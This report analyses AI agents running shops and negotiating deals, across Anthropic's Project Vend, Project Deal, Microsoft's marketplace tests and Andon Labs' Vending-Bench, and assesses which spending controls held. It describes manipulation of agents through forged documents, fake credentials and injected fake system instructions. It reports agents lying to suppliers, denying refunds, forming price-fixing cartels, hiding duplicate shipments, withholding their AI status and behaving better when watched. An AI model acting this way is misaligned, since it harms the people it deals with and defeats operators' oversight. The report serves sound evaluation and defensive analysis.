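Agents were fairly good from the start at turning down illegal or dangerous requests, but much worse at turning down bad deals. Claudius refused to sell methamphetamine in Anthropic's office, and Vendo refused to buy firearms for Fortune. These refusals could weaken under pressure, as when Claudius offered to buy cigarettes for the newsroom after first refusing. Agents also missed illegal requests that looked like ordinary business, such as the onion contract.

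Newer models have a similar weakness. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an agent negotiates to buy a product for a user. The user has a private maximum price, and the seller has a lower private minimum. The agent's score is the share of the gap between these two prices that it saves the user. If the maximum is $100 and the minimum is $60, a price of $70 scores 0.75 and a price of $100 scores zero.

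GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly all their purchases but scored close to zero. Microsoft Research also compared each step with what a competent negotiator would have done. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of its purchases, while the three newer models negotiated diligently in about 90% of theirs and still got poor prices.

Some sellers tried to manipulate the agents that were buying from them. The agents often refused to deal with these sellers, but those that did negotiate got about the same poor prices as they got from honest sellers. An agent can therefore get better at detecting manipulation without getting better at bargaining.

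### Trained to be helpful

If helpfulness is to blame, an agent's mistakes should benefit whoever is talking to it, as they usually did in the office shop. Anthropic reports that Claudius handed out discounts and free goods, and that employees even got it to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. The AI Village agents played Wordle when viewers asked them to.

The same readiness is useful in a shopkeeper. In the chat messages that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Stern asks for a brand of beef sticks, and Claudius agrees within the same minute and says it is already researching them. But the customer is in the conversation and the owner usually isn't, so nobody objects when a request would lose the shop money.

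Eagerness to please doesn't explain one of Claudius's most famous mistakes, which was failing to accept $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru. The sale would have made both the customer and the shop better off.

A helpful model can also protect its own side when it knows what is at stake. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had one agent sell coffee beans to another. The seller had ten beans and valued each at $4. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 benefited both. When GPT-5 played both sides without special tactics, all 1,000 negotiations ended in that range.

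Claudius had priced its tungsten cubes without finding out what they cost, so some of its apparent generosity may have been ignorance. That would also explain why Anthropic thought it helped so much to have Claudius do research before quoting a price. A direct way to test whether helpfulness caused the losses would be to run the same shop with a differently trained model. Anthropic reports no such comparison and says only that it suspects helpfulness was a cause.

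### Project Deal

An operator might hope to overcome an agent's helpfulness by telling it to bargain hard. Anthropic could test this in December 2025, when Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate.

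Each agent had $100 to spend, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold. The agents negotiated on Slack without consulting anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods in person, and one received a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Telling an agent to be aggressive made no statistically significant difference to whether its goods sold or how much it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had given higher asking prices in their interviews. Anthropic doubts that the agents were bad at following instructions, because one negotiated in the voice of an exasperated cowboy, as its owner had asked. But getting a lower price, unlike talking like a cowboy, requires the other side to concede.

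Training may keep agents accommodating regardless of their instructions. A simpler explanation could be that aggressive tactics don't work on other agents. In the office shop, stronger prompts did reduce discounts. Refusing a discount may be easier to teach through instructions because the agent only has to say no.

The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. The version that determined the real exchange used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, for every agent. In two of the others, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model.

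On average, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, between the same two people. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. Anthropic trains both models to be helpful, so the gap must come largely from differences in ability.

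The employees barely noticed. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. These averages could hide some unfair deals, because ratings of deals that cheated the buyer and deals that cheated the seller might cancel out. But the employees' rankings also showed no clear preference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

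The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Even so, people who judge their agent by how satisfied they feel may not notice that it loses a few dollars on every deal.

### No way to check who is speaking

Agents' inability to verify identities or documents seems to explain only some of their losses. An agent with this weakness should be vulnerable to any claim that would matter if it were true, which fits the invented votes for Seymour's name, the compliance rule that Barry made up and the forged board papers. If this were the whole explanation, the agent would hold firm once it had doubts and knew how to check. But Claudius and Seymour doubted the board papers, worked out a way to check them and still accepted them. Checking Long's identity would not have protected Claudius from her story about a Soviet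 vending machine either, since the story didn't depend on who she was.

Models can also disregard claims they have no means of checking. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents spent play money on restaurant meals and home repairs for imaginary customers. They compared honest business descriptions with five kinds of manipulation:

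- False credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin restaurant guide.
- Invented popularity, such as 50,000 satisfied customers.
- Warnings about food poisoning at nearby competitors.
- A fake system instruction to always choose this restaurant.
- A fake emergency alert claiming that the competitors were closed or under FBI investigation.

The last two are prompt injections.

| Model | Credentials, popularity and fear | Prompt injection |
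|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the emergency alert |
| GPT-4o | Some extra payments to the manipulators | Manipulators received all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Credentials and popularity brought extra payments | Manipulators received all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Credentials and popularity brought extra payments | Manipulators received all payments |

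Microsoft Research's shorter account, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), names Sonnet 4 as the model that resisted everything. The paper names Sonnet 4.5, which is probably correct because Huang and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, also name that version.

Sonnet 4.5 also ran the newsroom's second shop, where it accepted the forged board papers. Manipulators in the simulation wrote one description and could not revise it after seeing an agent's reaction, but Long could keep trying. The shop's model also had fewer guardrails. Either difference could explain why the same model did so much worse in the newsroom.

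Sonnet 4.5 resisted false claims, but in a separate test of how agents chose among competing offers, it took the first one 93% of the time in one setting and 100% in another. All the models that completed purchases strongly favoured the first offer, which gave businesses more reason to answer quickly than to charge less.

Newer tests of false authority have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues reported in May 2026 that models resisted familiar appeals to authority and sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning. But sellers sometimes gave in to a more unusual false appeal, in which a buyer cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that supposedly limited the price to $2 a bean. Microsoft lists authority appeals among the tactics that worked in SocialReasoning-Bench, but doesn't say on which models.

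These results suggest that models have become better at recognising common tricks than unusual ones. They don't show how a newer agent would handle Long's documents. A made-up treaty on coffee prices is easier to doubt than minutes that name real colleagues, and an agent can check whether a treaty exists more easily than it can check what happened at a private meeting.

### A crowded context window

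Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a full context window made Claudius lose track of its goals. If so, Claudius should have been firm at first and become easier to sway as messages accumulated, which is consistent with the newsroom's first week.

Agents can make bad deals without a long conversation. In its first months in the office, Claudius often quoted a low price as soon as someone asked for a product. Some sellers in the coffee negotiations accepted a loss within five turns.

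Forgetting alone also doesn't explain why Claudius's mistakes so often favoured customers, since an agent that had lost track of its prices might overcharge as often as it undercharged. The content of the customers' messages may have influenced it. Customers rarely ask to pay more, so a context window full of their requests contains far more arguments for generosity than for profit.

In a similar test, Bansal and colleagues gave agents between 3 and 100 search results. The agents made worse purchases when they had more results to read. The value of what customers received minus what they paid fell by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 4% for GPT-4o.

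Models that exchanged more messages did not always see their results fall further. According to Microsoft Research, Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred businesses per customer, and its result fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. Sonnet 4 exchanged far fewer messages but fell from about 1,800 to 600, often because it contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. A crowded context window seems to make some models choose badly, to a degree that varies by model.

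To separate the effect of conversation length from that of persuasion, a tester would have to make the same request at the start of a conversation and again after a hundred irrelevant messages. Neither Anthropic nor Stern reports trying this in the shops.

### A supervisor built on the same model

If Seymour failed because it shared Claudius's model, it should have accepted the same bad arguments, and it did usually give in when Claudius asked for leniency. Anthropic also compares the two agents' nightly talk of transcendence to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had described in its report on Claude 4. A supervisor from another developer might have been less likely to join in.

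This can't explain the losses before Seymour arrived. Seymour also refused some requests and was suspicious of the board papers at first. Other experiments show that two copies of a model don't have to end up agreeing. In SocialReasoning-Bench, when Gemini 3 Flash played the seller against another copy of itself, the seller still got almost all of the available value.

However, the Gemini agents had opposing goals, while Claudius and Seymour were supposed to run one business together. Seymour also relied on Claudius's reports, so it received customers' stories from an agent that had already accepted them. A different model in Seymour's place would have received the same one-sided account. Anthropic doesn't report trying one, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from using the same model for both agents and how much from the way they worked together.

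### Many people, many attempts

Even an agent that resists nearly every attempt will eventually fail if enough people keep trying. If this explains the losses, agents should fail on a small share of attempts but lose a lot of money wherever many people take part. Freysa fits this pattern closely, with one failure in 482 messages.

Huang and colleagues measured the failure rate for unusual tactics. They had a model invent about 30,000 negotiating strategies inspired by Wikipedia articles on subjects as unrelated to coffee as Aboriginal Australian history and the mathematics of neural networks. One buyer claimed that its payment software was mathematically unable to pay more than $3 a bean. Another treated the beans as hostages and offered a ransom.

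GPT-5 then sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Huang and colleagues think these strategies worked because safety training mostly covers tricks that fool people, so the models had not learned how to respond to absurd ones and, being helpful, went along with them.

Even a 0.5% failure rate adds up over many attempts. If each attempt is independent, an agent with that rate has about a 50% chance of failing at least once in 140 attempts. If 70 people make ten attempts each, the chance rises to 97%. The newsroom's agents may have had a quite different failure rate. Its journalists also learned from one another's attempts, which made them more dangerous than this calculation assumes. The Wall Street Journal describes them working in small groups to outsmart the machine.

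An agent will probably face people trying to manipulate it if strangers can message it for free and it controls something worth taking. Supporters of the agents could still call such tests unfair, because few real shops have 70 customers trying to ruin them. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that their owners and other people could contact by email and on the chat platform Discord. The researchers used methods that included impersonation and social engineering, and they argue that publicly available agents will inevitably face such situations.

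But persistence can't explain every bad deal. Claudius lost money on tungsten cubes when customers just asked to buy them. In Project Deal, Haiku got worse prices than Opus even though nobody was trying to trick it. In SocialReasoning-Bench, the honest sellers needed at most ten rounds of ordinary negotiation to get almost everything the buyer could pay.

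## Were these agents used to cheat or harm other people?

When people talked agents out of money, the agents' operators usually bore the loss. Outsiders could also come to harm if a criminal used an agent to earn or move money, or if an agent hurt bystanders by mistake or cheated the people it dealt with to make more money. The experiments produced several cases of harm by mistake, but the best evidence of cheating for profit comes from simulations.

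### Could criminals use such an agent?

After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warned that malicious people could soon use agents like Claudius to finance their activities. It added that more capable AIs might one day have their own reasons to acquire resources without human oversight. In *Vending-Bench*, the paper that introduced their simulated business, Backlund and Petersson (2025) write that an AI would need to acquire capital in many of the scenarios in which it becomes dangerous. They worry that developers who train models to do well on the test might make them better at acquiring it.

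The experiments could not show how likely agents are to be used to cheat or harm people, because the operators were friendly, gave the agents harmless tasks and kept the sums small. The agents could find suppliers, advertise and take payments, which a criminal might find useful. But almost nobody bought anything from Andon Labs' fifteen online businesses, and a criminal would have the same problem.

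None of these projects produced a documented case of a criminal using an agent to hold or launder money. The closest cases are the thefts from AIXBT and from Grok's wallet, in which an agent sent the money to the thief. But those agents worked for the victims, and the thieves didn't need agents of their own to receive the money. Some people profited when Truth Terminal promoted tokens, but Ayrey controlled its wallets. Criminal use may well exist elsewhere, but public experiments are unlikely to reveal it because criminals have good reason to keep their agents' logs secret.

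### Harm by mistake

The AI Village agents sent charities unsolicited emails containing false claims, and Mona sent the Swedish police a sketch of a street it had never seen. These mistakes mostly wasted people's time.

A simulated case shows how much worse a mistake could be for a small supplier. In one run of the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before a delivery had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept its money. It emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The supplier was simulated, but a real one would have received these threats after delivering the goods.

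Luna's decision not to tell job applicants that it was an AI was different, because Luna expected this to help the shop. Vending-Bench gives agents many more chances to gain from this kind of conduct.

### A vending machine made of text

In the first version of the simulation, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate its machine. It searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. Overnight, GPT-4o writes their replies, using real information about each company. To place an order, the agent must give the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later. A second agent, which stands in for a human helper, moves them into the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash.

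The program uses a formula in place of customers. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly demand reacts to price. If the elasticity is 2, charging 10% more than the reference price cuts sales by about 20%. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and choice of products, and adds some random variation.

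A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash, including any still in the machine, plus the purchase price of its unsold stock.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, OpenAI's o3-mini with $907, and GPT-4o with $335, which was less than it started with. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. The averages include some very bad runs, and in its worst one Sonnet sold nothing.

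Most failures began when the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived as soon as the expected date came, although it might not arrive until later that day. When the agent tried to stock the goods, it got an error message. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent often responded to an imaginary emergency instead. The run in which Sonnet reported the daily fee to the FBI went wrong this way. A full context window doesn't explain these breakdowns well, since Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled up.

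### Dishonest suppliers and rival machines

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but lasts a simulated year and is harder. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or don't honor the deals they advertise, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds.

The score is now only the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count. The system prompt tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a blunter instruction to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Both wordings give the agent a reason to lie without telling it to.

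An agent that withholds a refund seems to lose nothing later, because the influences on sales that Andon Labs mentions include the weekday, season, weather and price, but not the machine's reputation. A real shop could lose that customer, and the customer could dispute the card payment.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored separately. In the July 2026 games, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms, according to the business news site Inc. Russia (2026). They could also complain to management, which accepted their messages but never intervened.

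Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports the newest scores. Each model ran six times alone, and then all three competed against each other in four Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for xAI's Grok 4.7.

The table gives average balances from five or six solo runs per model. The reported conduct comes from both solo runs and Arena games.

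| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, ignored refund requests, took part in cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
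| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price agreement and broke it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

### Invented prices

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the message, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

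One of Opus 5.5's lies easily meets this standard. It multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. It quoted $0.95 for a can of Coca-Cola, which means it had paid about $1.20. It also claimed the arrangement had lasted for months, when it had lasted about three weeks.

In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused its request to lower the price to $1.00. The model falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

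Opus 4.6 had done much the same in February. According to Claude World, it got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer and ordered from no one else. It had in fact ordered from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

Some agents went beyond bargaining. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw from sale. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers that had sent an order twice by mistake. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 never lied directly to a customer but deliberately ignored messages from people who were owed a refund.

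### Price agreements and broken promises

Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its Arena rivals to a price-fixing cartel that was to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that the model also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, denied this months later in the simulation, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

The behavior of Anthropic's later models improved and then worsened. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels than with earlier models and no cases of the deception seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Less than two weeks later, the company tested another Anthropic model, Fable 5, and found deception again. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model's plan to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then dictate its prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable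 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. In July it played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sol made the first proposal, which was that nobody should sell drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol set its own price at $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the $2.14 price the next day, Sol complained to the management and demanded that Opus be penalized for breaking the agreement.

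According to Inc. Russia, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus also sold goods to competitors at a wholesale discount if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

Even so, TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished second in the July Arena with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest balance, $11,182, but that figure is its solo average.

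The later Opus 5.5, by contrast, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. It also earned less than Opus 5 in the solo runs, but refusing to collude can't be the reason, because those runs had no rivals to collude with.

### Does dishonesty pay?

An invented quote can lower a supplier's price, but honest models can also do well. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in the table and never lied. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a similar result for two older models, in which GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. That report relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an interest in the outcome. In the solo runs, though, Opus 4.7 earned about $3,400 more than GPT-5.5.

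The models also differ in how well they find suppliers, plan and set prices, so their balances don't measure how much any of them gained by cheating. Small differences also mean little with so few runs. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but the margin of error on the leaderboard is more than $1,000 either way for both.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company, Andon Labs. Its main customers are AI laboratories, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, so it has been publishing unflattering findings about the kind of company that pays it. That makes the findings somewhat more credible, although reports of a vending-machine cartel also attract publicity. The research institute Epoch AI lists the scores too, but its *Vending-Bench 2* takes them from Andon Labs' public leaderboard and is not an independent check.

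### Did the models know it was a game?

If a model knows that the suppliers are programs and that only the final balance counts, its lies may reveal little about how it would treat real people. Manthorpe writes that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers conceded that the models knew this and that the test yields individual observations rather than a firm basis for comparing how trustworthy the models are.

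Petersson doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do. His reply is fair, because an agent that mistakes a real shop for a test could cheat real customers while treating the situation as a game, as the poker player does. Claudius and other agents have often been wrong about their circumstances.

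The objection also doesn't easily explain why the models differ so much. GPT-6 Astra never lied, although it played by the same rules as GPT-6 Sol, and Opus 5.5 turned down cartels that Opus 5 had joined. If knowing that it's a game were enough to make a model cheat, all of them should have cheated. Some models seem more willing than others to treat a profit target as permission to cheat, at least in a simulation.

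A model's awareness that it is being tested makes its good conduct harder to interpret. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes Opus 4.8, one of the better-behaved models, as "scared of getting caught". A model that behaves well because it suspects someone is checking may behave worse when it thinks nobody is.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the runs with a sentence in the prompt that forbids lying and price-fixing. If the misconduct stopped, operators would have a simple remedy, and the models would probably have been treating it as allowed by the rules of the game. If it continued, the comparison with poker would no longer excuse it, because a player who breaks the stated rules is cheating.

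### Real customers

There is no documented case of an agent in any of the real businesses systematically withholding refunds or fixing prices with competitors. In Anthropic's office shops, refunds tripled after Seymour arrived. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms, with agents making all the business decisions. It found the agents too eager to please.

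This is only mildly reassuring, because those agents ran on older models than the ones that lied in Vending-Bench 2 and dealt with people who could easily complain to the operators. They also had no rival agents nearby with which to form a cartel. Make Me a Million-Bench is a better test because its agents compete for profit from strangers, but they have had hardly any customers to cheat.

In the closest real-world parallels, the agents misled people who weren't customers. Luna kept silent towards applicants and Mona impersonated Andon Labs employees, both for the sake of the business. Two cases are too few to show how common such deception is, but they make it hard to argue that agents deceive only in simulations.

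### From being cheated to cheating

Older models were easier to exploit. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much in Vending-Bench 2. It paid one that turned out to have gone out of business, and bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6. Several newer models bargain much harder, partly by lying.

Agents are still at risk of being cheated, even though cheating by agents has become a concern too. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors but earned less, and Backlist quotes a post that gives weak resistance to adversarial agents as one reason. GPT-6 Astra's record, however, suggests that a model can protect itself without being dishonest. Being cheated also remains a problem outside the simulation. Grok's wallet lost at least $150,000 in May 2026, and in Microsoft's negotiation test newer models still paid honest sellers almost as much as their users could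 afford.

Better models therefore add the danger that an agent will lie to suppliers, without yet removing the danger that it will be too trusting. Lying is harder for an operator to notice, because it lowers costs, whereas an agent that is too trusting loses money and gives the operator a reason to investigate. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending machines at several sites, similarly notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded. It adds that Business Arena, a benchmark based on an online shop, traces gains and losses to particular actions. Judged by bank balance alone, GPT-6 Sol looks like a slightly less successful Astra, at about an eighth of the computing cost. An operator would have to read its emails to find out that it had lied to suppliers.

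## Which spending controls held, and which failed?

The operators tried nine kinds of control, from a sentence in the prompt to keeping the money out of the agent's reach. The most reliable worked even when the agent was wrong about whether to spend. But most of them covered only payments, and several agents lost money without paying anyone.

| Control | Meant to stop | Where operators used it | Result |
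|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules in the prompt | Unprofitable or forbidden deals | Office shops, newsroom, Freysa | Failed under persuasion |
| Supervising agent | Discounts and giveaways | Office shops, newsroom | Fewer discounts but more refunds; failed against forged papers |
| Mandatory procedures | Careless quotes | Office shops | Held in ordinary trade; never tested against fraud |
| Human approval of purchases | Bad orders | Office shops, newsroom, Andon Market | Mixed |
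| Cap per order | One large bad order | Newsroom | No reported breach, but hardly tested |
| Total budget | Unlimited spending | Newsroom, Andon Market, café | Probably failed in the newsroom; held at Andon Market up to September 2026 |
| Human custody | Transfers by the bot | Truth Terminal | Held |
| Direct payment to the recipient | Misuse of donations | AI Village | Held |
| Approval of outreach | Unwanted messages | AI Village | Hardly tested |

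### Payments are only one way to lose money

A purchase cap limits the money that leaves through payments to suppliers. It does not limit free goods, refunds, store credit, wages or contracts. Claudius's discounts, its sales below cost and the newsroom's free snacks all fall outside such a cap. An operator who wants to know the worst case has to add up three things:

greatest possible loss = cash available + stock on hand at cost + obligations the agent can create

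Cash available includes any credit the agent can draw on, such as the limit on a company card. Stock counts at the price the operator paid for it. Obligations are promises that someone must honour later, such as store credit, a wage or a guaranteed price.

Suppose an agent has $1,000 and can place orders of up to $80 without approval, as in the second version of the newsroom shop. It can spend $960 on twelve orders without exceeding the cap, so the real limit is the balance. The cap still helps, because a single mistake costs at most $80 and the operator has a dozen chances to notice a pattern. At one order a day, the operator has almost two weeks to notice, but Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, once placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours.

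If those twelve orders bring in $960 worth of snacks, the shop has only exchanged cash for stock and hasn't lost anything yet. The loss comes when the agent sets every price to zero, and a purchase cap can't prevent that because the agent isn't buying anything.

Obligations can push a shop's loss above its balance. Seymour Cash's onion contract fixed the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price had doubled, the shop would have owed $260, although nobody had approved a payment. A shop with $1,000 and no stock could lose up to $1,260 in that case. If the price tripled, the shop would owe $520, and the loss would keep growing with the price unless the contract capped it.

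That contract was illegal, but any promise to cover a price increase carries the same risk. In a simpler case, Claudius offered an employee a job at $10 an hour, which would have cost $400 for a 40-hour week.

The agent's running costs are also an obligation, and they grow with everything it reads and writes. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Andon Market took in about $20,000 in its first five months and that Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the model. A limit on Luna's company card would not have reduced that bill.

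### Rules, supervisors and checklists

Operators have to rely partly on written rules, because a prompt can cover any kind of loss, including those that no payment system can detect. Anthropic found that stronger prompts reduced Claudius's unwise discounts. But a written rule works only if the model recognises that it applies and then follows it. Freysa's rule against releasing the money failed because the model did not recognise that it applied.

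Newer models still overlook rules. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. An employee said they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue", although it had written an attendance policy months earlier.

Seymour was supposed to catch what Claudius missed, but it could also grant exceptions. Customers who could persuade Claudius therefore had a good chance of getting Seymour's consent too.

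Andon Labs uses a different kind of supervisor at Andon Market. According to News Anyway, a guardrail system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt and, when Luna breaks a rule, alerts staff, who can intervene over Slack. This design avoids Seymour's main weakness, because the system only raises an alarm and a person decides what to do. However, the alarm may come after the agent has made a promise or paid for something. The system may also miss violations of rules that aren't in the prompt. Luna's attendance policy was in a handbook it had written, which could explain why the lateness went on for so long. Andon Labs has not published how many alerts the system raised or how many problems it missed.

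According to etailment, which cites Spiegel, Andon Labs also had to intervene several times over employment law because Luna did not reliably follow the rules unless the employees paid attention to them. A breach can create a debt to an employee, which a purchase cap would not prevent.

In Anthropic's shops, requiring Claudius to look up the supplier's price before quoting its own worked better than either the general instruction to make a profit or the supervisor, although the requirement was also only text in a prompt. This was probably because it told Claudius what to do at a particular moment and gave it a fact to work with. Customers had much more room to argue when Claudius was only told to be profitable, because it then had to weigh profit against their stories.

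It is not known whether a determined customer could have talked Claudius out of the check. Checkout software that refused any price below cost would be safer. It would have stopped Claudius from selling tungsten cubes at a loss and giving away snacks, even if Claudius was wrong about its customers or the board of directors.

### When a person has to approve

A person who reviews an agent's decisions can catch those that make no commercial sense, like the $1 million offer that Andon Labs' staff stopped. But approval protects the money only if the approver wants to protect it, has time to check the decision and has accurate information.

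Stern, who had to approve the newsroom's first purchases, was writing an article and had no stake in the profit. An ordinary company could have a similar conflict of interest if the employee who asks for a new laptop also approves the agent's orders.

None of the experiments measured how well people review purchases in a hurry. Vendo, the agent that bought supplies for Fortune's conference, could have put an approver in that position because it ordered everything the night before. The approver would have had to accept even an odd list or risk having no supplies.

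An agent can also deceive an approver, even if it isn't trying to steal anything. The Swedish police faced this risk when they received a sketch that Mona had invented. An operator who reads only the agent's own records faces it too. Vendo's records included purchases it had never made.

Even an attentive and honest approver may not see both prices in a deal. Someone reviewing the tungsten cube order, for example, could see what the cubes cost but not necessarily what Claudius had promised to sell them for. The approval screen should show both.

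Having a person approve every order also becomes harder as a business grows. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that its seven vending machines had made a little over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 each. One person can read every order at that scale. With a thousand machines, the company would need many approvers, or a few people would approve most orders without reading them.

Andon Labs has little faith in this control, and its profile on Y Combinator's website states that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". The company has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to build organisations that run without such people. Even so, Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* reports that Andon Labs staff approve Luna's significant purchases, and they also reviewed the dismissal. The experiments support the weaker claim that an approver can stop some bad orders but can't be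 the only protection.

### Caps and budgets

No one has reported that Claudius exceeded the newsroom's $80 cap, but that is weak evidence that the cap worked. The journalists got everything for free by changing the prices, so they had little reason to try to get around the cap.

The cap might not have prevented the most famous purchase of the first week either, because a cap of this kind only determines which orders a person reviews. A PlayStation costs far more than $80, so the order would presumably have gone to a person for approval. In the newsroom that person was Stern, who had already approved a PlayStation.

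The newsroom's total budget apparently failed to limit the damage, as it should have even if every other control on payments failed. Claudius ended the first week in the red, so purchases must have continued after the balance reached zero, unless Stern's figure includes losses other than cash. Showing the balance on a dashboard does not limit spending, so the payment system has to refuse any order that the balance can't cover.

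Luna has stayed within its $100,000. According to etailment, just over $60,000 was left after five months. At that rate, the rest would last until about spring 2027, two years before the lease ends.

However, Luna's remaining budget understates the shop's losses. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month and about $20,000 in model fees add up to about $57,500. Even if all of the shop's revenue went back into the budget, only about $60,000 can have left it, so almost nothing would have been left for stock, wages, painters and a muralist. Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs from other funds.

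A company can also limit its losses through its legal structure. News Anyway reports that Andon Market is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which belongs to Andon Labs. If a subsidiary signs a contract it can't pay for, its owner usually doesn't have to pay. But Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff itself, so this structure would not protect it from the shop's two largest obligations.

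### Keeping the money out of reach

Ayrey managed Truth Terminal's wallets, so nobody could talk the bot into transferring funds. Human custody worked as a spending control, but whoever legally owned the gifts had to rely on Ayrey's honesty.

AI Village went further, since donations went through a fundraising platform and even its staff didn't need to handle them. The agents had no donated cash and no stock to lose. They could still make false promises to donors, but those promises would not let a stranger take donations that had already arrived.

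Direct payment suits fundraising because the agent doesn't need to spend what it raises. It can't work the same way for a shop, where the agent has to pay suppliers.

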